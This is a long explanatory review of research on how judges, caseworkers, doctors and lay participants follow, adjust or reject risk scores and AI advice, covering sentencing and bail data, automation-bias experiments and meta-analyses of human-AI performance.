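Virginia has used a points system in sentencing nonviolent felons since 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more prior adult incarcerations add 9. If the total is below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, which the judge can ignore. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who are similar except for the box. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Virginia uses a separate score for sex offenders, and crossing its first cutoff raises the top of the recommended sentencing range. This made incarceration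 6 percentage points more likely and sentences about 34% longer.

A small difference in the score could therefore change a sentence. The cutoff was partly an accident of policy. Virginia wanted to free prison beds by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders, so its Sentencing Commission set the cutoff so that the lowest-scoring quarter fell below it, instead of weighing the harm of a needless sentence against that of a new crime. In July 2004 the commission raised the cutoff by three points, so some defendants who would have missed the recommendation in June got it in July. Stevenson and Doleac did not swap models as Lee and colleagues did, but a rival model that moved someone across the cutoff would presumably have had the same effect on sentencing.

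A change in Kentucky law helps separate the effect of a risk score from the effect of the advice attached to it. Judges there already had a risk score for people awaiting trial, with 0 to 5 points counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011 a new law left the scoring unchanged but recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares cases just below 14 points with cases just above, before and after the law. Near that cutoff, the recommendation alone made judges 30 to 40% more likely to set no money bail. The range allows for the fact that the law also required judges to consider the score. Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80% of cases, so most of the change must have come from the advice.

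Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to the legislature instead of the judge. Several Virginia judges gave Stevenson and Doleac a similar account in interviews. Neither study measured blame directly, but the timing of elections offers some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they went back to normal. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. The same judge could therefore respond differently to the same recommendation depending on how close the election was.

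### How far readers depart from the output

Virginia's judges followed only 44% of recommendations to divert a defendant. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. Judges don't account for all of the variation, because most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence.

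A reader can also agree with an output without having used it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, in a random selection of bail hearings. The assessment came with a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decisions matched 69.9% of the recommendations when the judge hadn't seen them and 75.5% when the judge had. The difference is 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

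The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% without the assessment to 25.6% with it, but the trial's counts suggest that decisions shifted in both directions. When the assessment favoured cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the assessment and 52% after seeing it. When the assessment favoured a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the assessment and 11% after seeing it. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the overall rate alone would make it look as if the assessment had no effect.

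Court records can't show what a judge believed before seeing the score. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) recorded people's beliefs before they saw an AI's output in a simpler task. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. An AI then labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers.

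Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups. By the rules of probability, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is over 21 should go up to 80% after hearing "Over 21", a rise of 30 points. Someone who starts at 5% should go up to only about 17%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain of the opposite, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a firm belief. This pattern appeared whether or not they knew how accurate the AI was. For those who didn't know, it isn't necessarily a mistake, because a flat contradiction might be a good reason to doubt their own judgment.

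One message can therefore lead two people to different decisions because they started with different beliefs. People also differ in how they revise their beliefs. By the researchers' test, only 47% of participants had a point beyond which confirming advice no longer moved them, and the estimated point varied from person to person. Experts may hold on to their first opinions even more firmly. Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and others, whose estimates suggest that radiologists reading X-rays with AI assistance gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own first opinions. If so, two radiologists who disagree about a scan will often still disagree after seeing the same output.

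### Which differences are arbitrary?

An institution could get identical decisions from identical outputs by removing the human readers. It keeps them because they may know something the model doesn't, or have to serve a purpose that the model's designers left out. A difference between two readers' decisions is legitimate if a fact about the case or a purpose of the decision explains it, and arbitrary if the only explanation is who read the output. An institution can test which it is, at least roughly, by checking what the departures from the output correlate with.

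A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusually good test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, alongside what the caller says and the family's official records. If the predicted risk of removal from the home reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. It later emerged that some scores were wrong because the system had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database queries were wrongly returning zeros.

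De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed was wrong, even when that meant asking a supervisor, which suggests they weren't overriding it on a whim. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this to their access to the correct records. This is plausible, since a worker who could see a family's long history with the agency had grounds to doubt a low score.

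This is good evidence that discretion worked as intended, but it has limits. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones. "Correct" here means the score the model would have produced from the right inputs, which could still be wrong about the child. The result is also an average over many workers, so it doesn't show that two of them would have treated the same call alike.

Other work on the same hotline supports this. According to Lee and colleagues, Cheng, Stapleton and others (2022) found that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20% under the algorithm alone but was 9% under the workers' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced. The two findings are compatible because the first compares the workers with the algorithm, while the second compares the workers before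 and after they had it. However, a smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions were better, because a county could also narrow it by investigating white families needlessly.

Readers don't always catch errors in both directions equally. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts in which mistakes by court staff had made some recommended sentences too high or too low. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too low.

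In Kentucky, by contrast, an earlier version of the bail paper (Albright, 2024) estimated that the 2011 recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, after adjusting for their exact risk scores. Before the law, the rates had been almost the same, at 31% and 30%. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) similarly reports that judges in New York City do not follow the recommendations and are inconsistent across races.

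Most of Kentucky's gap came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less. The average response was 15 points, and it was about 4 points weaker for every additional ten percentage points in that share. Each judge could therefore have applied one standard to all their defendants while the state as a whole still treated people with identical scores differently by race.

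On the 2024 estimates, which combine low- and moderate-risk cases, the smaller part of the problem seems to come from individual judges reading the same score differently by race, though this is the more familiar explanation. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes the view that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and high risk for a Black one. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), a set of conference slides covering 383,080 bail decisions, found some sign of this. Among moderate-risk defendants, a racial gap remained even within the decisions of the same judge in the same month.

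The Kentucky judges might have had good reasons that the score left out. The 2019 analysis accounted for the charges and the defendants' records, which did not explain the gap. Albright also considers judges' experience and how often the people they released had missed court or been rearrested. Local rates of missed hearings could be a legitimate reason, since a statewide score may be wrong for a particular county. But if local facts justified less leniency towards people with a given score, we would expect a gap before 2011 as well. The gap appeared only when judges got a recommendation and responded to it unequally, which makes arbitrariness the better explanation but doesn't prove it.

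Information and time partly explain the difference between the hotline and the bail courts. The hotline workers could compare the score with the records behind it, while Kentucky's judges had a few minutes and a short phone call from a pretrial officer. Extra information can be useful elsewhere too. In a Georgia State University trial that Lee and colleagues describe, student advisers worked with an algorithm's output, and about two-thirds of their interventions were plausibly based on context that the algorithm lacked.

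A reader can also depart from an output without claiming to know more. Virginia's judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac built their own measure of the risk of reoffending and found that it did not explain when judges departed from the recommendations, so the judges were apparently not correcting the prediction. The points system counts youth as a danger, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy, because the young are less to blame. Judges who follow that tradition are considering how much punishment a defendant deserves, which the score was never meant to measure. Practical differences also matter, and Stevenson and Doleac cite evidence that judges divert more people in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment.

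Courts have treated arbitrariness as a legal fault as well as a statistical one. *Judging Risk* describes how a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the cash-bail system of Harris County, Texas, where individual judges' decisions had been arbitrary in practice, violated the constitutional right to due process. That ruling applied to a whole system, but discretion within one system can be legitimate in some respects and arbitrary in others. The Virginia judges who were lenient toward young defendants were also about three percentage points less likely to divert high-scoring Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences, a difference that no accepted purpose of sentencing explains.

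Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had been forced to follow the score, which would have ended both practices. Adopting the score had already raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants', and full compliance would have raised it by 15. Treating identical scores identically would not have closed the racial gap either. In the main simulation, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 points relative to white defendants', because their scores were higher to begin with. That increase faded when the simulation replaced release with a short jail term for some of the low scorers. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall.

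## How often do people follow a wrong answer, and when is that reasonable?

Court records show how often judges follow a recommendation, but seldom whether it was wrong. Experimenters can plant the errors themselves, as researchers studying cockpit automation did in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Those who flew without the computer did better than those who had it, even though the computer was very reliable. According to *Automation*, a NASA report on this research, the computer led people to miss some events but modestly improved their performance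 wherever it made no error.

Researchers call it an *omission error* when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a *commission error* when someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. With a chatbot, commission errors are the main danger. People may fail to check the other evidence, check it and dismiss it, or look at it without taking it in. Alberdi (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" can obscure these differences and lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy, since training and new procedures don't address every cause. Most experiments record only what people accepted, so they can't distinguish between these causes.

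### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the most detailed recent figures, from three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The experiments used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

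Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on each problem. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short and confident explanation. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (15 in the paper's abstract).

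The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because the planted answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on ten cents and then read "ten cents" counts as having followed the chatbot. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm, but it also covers problems on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If having it available made no difference on those problems, then for every 100 wrong answers people read, they accepted about 80 and gave about 27 fewer right answers than they would have alone (14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points).

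The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet access to it raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. On these figures, access helps on average if the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time, because its right answers raise accuracy more than its wrong answers lower it. The 36% threshold is specific to a test on which most unaided answers are wrong. For people who would get nearly everything right by themselves, a chatbot can raise accuracy only slightly but could lower it much more.

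Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Confidence averaged 65.3% among people without the chatbot and 77.0% among people with it, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more of the wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

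In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. These participants overruled 42.3% of the wrong answers, against 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious. The design doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also could have helped participants notice that the chatbot was often wrong. Users outside a laboratory seldom learn so quickly whether an answer was right.

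Even so, a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy at least as much in the paid group as in the unpaid group. Each participant attempted one problem without the chatbot, and the paid group got 64.2% of these right. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group got 45.5% right, a drop of about 19 points. The unpaid group's accuracy fell about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. Payment and feedback made people more accurate with or without the chatbot, so they also had more right answers that a wrong chatbot could change.

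Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they count 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer as surrender. But they classify cases by the final answer alone, so a participant who scrutinised the chatbot's explanation and was mistakenly convinced by it would also count as having surrendered.

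### Giving up "I don't know"

The participants in those experiments had to answer. In ordinary life people can also decline, and a chatbot might change how often they do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation, and could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a model trained mostly on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

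In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment (Study 1b) with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it.

In three further experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

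| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, about a third as often as people without it (27.5%). They attempted more questions and got fewer right, so, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, some of them must have given up a correct answer they knew or could have reached. In Study 2, the only one that asked about confidence, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

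Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. But payment fell far short of offsetting the effect of the AI. In Study 2, the paid group with AI got 17% right, declined 2% and got about 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of 6.4 cents a question, compared with about 1.3 cents for the paid group without AI.

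Shaw argues, in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. The difference matters for measuring how often people seek advice and what they ask. It seems to matter less for measuring how often they decline to answer, since they did so about as rarely with a live model as with recorded answers, and about as rarely when they asked for advice as when it appeared unasked.

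These results don't measure how often people end up with wrong answers in daily life. The researchers picked the questions because the model failed on them, so a figure like 9.2% correct reflects their choice of questions as much as the participants' behaviour. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were often right on five of the questions but failed on the sixth, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. To measure the everyday error rate, researchers would need a sample of the questions people really ask, along with the models they really use.

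Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, participants who declined to answer less often can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. This judges them with hindsight, because nobody had told them that the questions were picked to defeat the model, and someone who has had good answers about films from chatbots has some reason to try another. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving if it is more likely right than wrong, and the paid participants with AI in Study 2 rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. They were right to answer at that level of confidence, but they were too confident because they did not recognise the questions as a kind that a model trained on text would find hard. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether declining falls as far when the advice is usually right. If it does, much of the fall would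 be an improvement.

### Doctors and planted errors

Experts can also follow wrong advice in their own field, not only on film trivia and short puzzles. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

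Experience therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the later ones more than they deserved.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan with a real chatbot in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put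 errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

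Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source would worsen doctors' diagnoses. A doctor who reads a misleading textbook entry or hears a colleague's mistaken opinion will also diagnose worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. This is a good objection because the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human or a book. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. That measure counts any influence from bad advice as automation bias, even if the doctor weighed the advice carefully against the other evidence. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers could give two groups the same wrong advice and tell one that it came from a chatbot and the other that it came from a senior colleague.

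The trial also had no group without advice, so its 14-point difference combines the harm that wrong recommendations did with the help that right ones would have given. The two can differ greatly in size. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gap between people given right answers and people given wrong ones was nearly 40 points, but only 14 of those points were a loss compared with having no chatbot. The mammogram figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how far the radiologists fell below their unaided performance.

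These mistakes still matter to hospitals, even if a textbook could have caused them too. The patient still has the wrong diagnosis, and a chatbot may reach many more doctors than any one mistaken colleague. The trial also shows that doctors can still be misled after 20 hours of training, though without an untrained group it can't show whether the training helped. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy.

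People may accept wrong outputs less often in real clinics than when researchers plant them in experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, far below the 80% in the puzzle experiment, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Clinicians could check the heart tracing themselves, and many presumably knew that the software made this mistake, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

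### Right answers rejected

People also miss right answers because they distrust the machine. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when they would do better to continue. They called this *algorithm aversion*. Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*, which Shaw and Nave describe as a frequent preference for algorithmic over human judgment on structured tasks. Both findings can be true if people trust an algorithm at first and stop trusting it once they see it fail.

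Whether it is a mistake to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err depends on what the person already knew about its accuracy. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an algorithm is right 85% of the time or only 60% of the time. A first error is 40 ÷ 15, or about 2.7, times as likely to come from the worse algorithm, so the chance that this is the better algorithm drops from 50% to about 27%, and it is reasonable to trust it less. But if thousands of earlier cases have established that the algorithm is right 85% of the time, one more error is among the 15 expected in every 100 cases and gives little reason for new doubt.

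Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, identified a cause of under-reliance unrelated to doubts about the AI. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. After choosing a category, a worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes misclassified images that look easy to people. He included the warning about easy images partly so that a single blunder would not discourage workers from using the AI.

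The job paid $10, and about 30% of the workers would get a second job paying $20, based partly on scores from a human-resources specialist. For a randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew the specialist had instructions to judge only who would be most accurate in another round of the same task with the same AI.

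Workers whose use of the AI was visible switched answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for workers whose use was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent two seconds longer on their first choices, but these were no more accurate, and they were no better at deciding when to switch. Both groups would have scored higher, at about 85%, if they had always taken the AI's answer.

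Almog let the workers choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment, to find out what they were afraid of. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when workers expected the feedback to also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong records did not restore their use of the AI.

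The fear had some basis. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate others. Part of the raters' pay depended on the accuracy of a partner chosen with the help of those ratings. On average, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. A worker who expects such treatment can reasonably reject advice that is probably right, because the worker is penalized for appearing dependent, while most of the harm from errors falls on the employer. Almog expresses this as a threshold. Someone judged only on accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy, here 85%. If the worker expects a penalty for switching that is worth five points of accuracy, the threshold drops to 80%, and the worker keeps some answers despite believing the AI's are more likely to be right.

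Almog also cites evidence that professionals underuse recommendations in hiring, radiology and bail decisions. But a judge who departs from a score, like those in Virginia who were lenient to young defendants, has not necessarily rejected a right answer.

### When overruling pays

If a machine is right often enough, a person who always follows it will accept every one of its errors and still do better than a person who tries to catch them. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which explains their work to managers, gives the example of structured, well-defined tasks on which AI is more accurate than people. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA that goes further, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors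 oversee it may make care worse.

A short calculation shows when the objection holds. Let a be the probability that the AI is right, w the share of its wrong answers that a reader overrules, and r the share of its right answers that the reader overrules. Compared with always following, the reader gains a right answer in (1 − a) × w of all cases and loses one in a × r of them. Overruling therefore improves accuracy only if

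w / r > a / (1 − a)

If the AI is right half the time, overruling it helps as long as the reader is more likely to overrule a wrong answer than a right one. If it is right 90% of the time, the reader must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A reader who is fairly good at spotting errors can still fall short of this, because there are so many more right answers to reject by mistake.

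In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants overruled 20.2% of the AI's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Overruling at those rates helps only if the AI is right less than about 73% of the time. Their other experiments give different results.

| Condition | Wrong answers overruled | Right answers overruled | Ratio | Overruling helps if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
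| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 2.8 | 73% of the time |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 27.7% | 32.6% | 0.8 | 46% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 5.4 | 84% |

With only 30 seconds, participants rejected right answers at least as readily as wrong ones, so their objections did not help identify wrong answers. Some of these rejections may be answers that people did not finish in time. With payment and feedback, overruling was worthwhile against a much better machine. A current chatbot with no hidden instructions would very probably solve more than 84% of such short puzzles. If so, even the best group in the table would have done better to copy it.

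These percentages assume that everyone who overrules a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. Across the three experiments, people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot followed it in 73.2% of cases, corrected it in 19.7%, and overruled it but were still wrong in 7.1%. So when people overruled a wrong answer, they reached the right one only about three-quarters of the time. Allowing for that lowers the percentage for Study 1 from 73% to 67%. With payment and feedback, people who overruled a wrong answer got the right one nearly nine times in ten, so that percentage hardly changes, from 84% to 83%.

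The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the gain from each successful objection counts five times as much, and the limit for Study 1 rises from 73% to 93%. A pharmacist checking doses should therefore object far more often than someone answering film questions.

Readers can often do better by checking an answer than by simply following or overruling it. If a check is sure to reveal an error, it is worth making whenever the effort it takes is less than the harm from an error multiplied by the chance that the AI is wrong (1 − a). For example, if the AI is right 95% of the time and a mistake would take an hour to fix, such a check is worth making if it takes less than three minutes. The more accurate the AI, the less time a check is worth, unless the possible mistake is very serious.

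These results are averages over many questions, but Almog's threshold applies to a single one. When the AI disagrees with you, it is reasonable to keep your own answer only if you think it is more likely to be right than the AI's, judging by the AI's record. Your confidence has to be what it was before you saw the AI's answer, as it was for Almog's workers, because experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues both found that access to AI makes people more confident whether or not the AI is right. The record also has to come from questions of the same kind, since a chatbot that is right about nearly every film's director may be wrong about nearly every turtle's colour.

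## Is a person with an AI more accurate than the AI alone?

Doctors who use an AI may do better than they did without it but still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers therefore use two standards. *Augmentation* means that a person with an AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that a person with an AI does better than either one alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-disease experiment in which physicians were more accurate with an AI assistant than without it, but less accurate than the assistant alone. The assistant, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook before it answers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8%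 to 82.6%, and only one physician got worse. But the study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time.

In 31 cases the physicians rightly kept their own answer when CORA was wrong. In 67 others they gave a wrong answer although CORA's was right, nearly always because they kept a wrong first answer. The difference between these counts accounts for the five points they lost. A physician who always chose correctly between their own answer and CORA's would have scored 94%.

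No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question a second time. That doesn't affect the comparison with CORA alone.

The relevant standard depends on whether the AI could make the decision by itself. If a doctor has to make it, the hospital needs to know whether the AI helps the doctor. If the AI could decide alone, adding a doctor improves accuracy only if there is synergy.

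### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. The experiments measured different things, such as test scores, completion times and the quality of writing, so the analysis converts each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

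The standard deviation measures how much scores ordinarily vary. If people average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with an AI average 65.3, then g is 0.53. With bell-shaped scores, the average person with the AI would do better than about 70% of those without it. (The full formula also has a small correction for small samples, and the sign is reversed for measures such as errors, where lower is better.)

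People with AI did better than people alone (average g 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (average g −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). A 2024 analysis by the same three researchers found 0.64 and −0.23, respectively. It covered 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI, and shares almost no studies with the new one. The new interval for the second comparison includes −0.23, so we can't conclude that combinations of people and AI have got worse, but the shortfall persists with generative AI.

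The estimate for synergy is based on much less evidence. Most experimenters never test the AI alone, so only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, allow the comparison, and those experiments may be unusual. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to favour a score that is high partly by chance.

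Results also varied widely between experiments. A statistic called I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences instead of chance, and it was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. The average of −0.35 therefore can't be used to predict the result at a particular hospital or bank. For augmentation, gains were also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

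The results vary partly with who is better at the task to begin with. In the 2026 analysis, people gained a lot from AI when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. The 2024 analysis looked at synergy, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results. The combination typically beat both the person and the AI when people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These findings are compatible because a weak performer can gain a great deal from a strong adviser and still reject some of its right answers, as the physicians did with CORA. A strong performer has less to gain, but is probably better at recognising which advice to ignore.

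The 2024 results also varied by task, with combinations losing accuracy on decisions but gaining on creating content, such as text. In the 2026 results, augmentation and synergy were both greater when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, benefited less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The features also overlap, so an experiment that divided the work might have differed from others in its participants or its AI.

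AI agents did nearly all of the 2026 review. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, included 420 after looking at the full papers, and then extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did a second AI from a different company. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but as many as one paper in ten could plausibly still contain errors. The similarity to the 2024 results is more reassuring, because the researchers did that review by conventional means.

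### How right answers get lost

The physicians who used CORA had an advantage over most people who consult a chatbot, because CORA received the full question in the same wording the physicians saw. Someone with a headache has to decide what to tell the chatbot, and then what to take from its reply.

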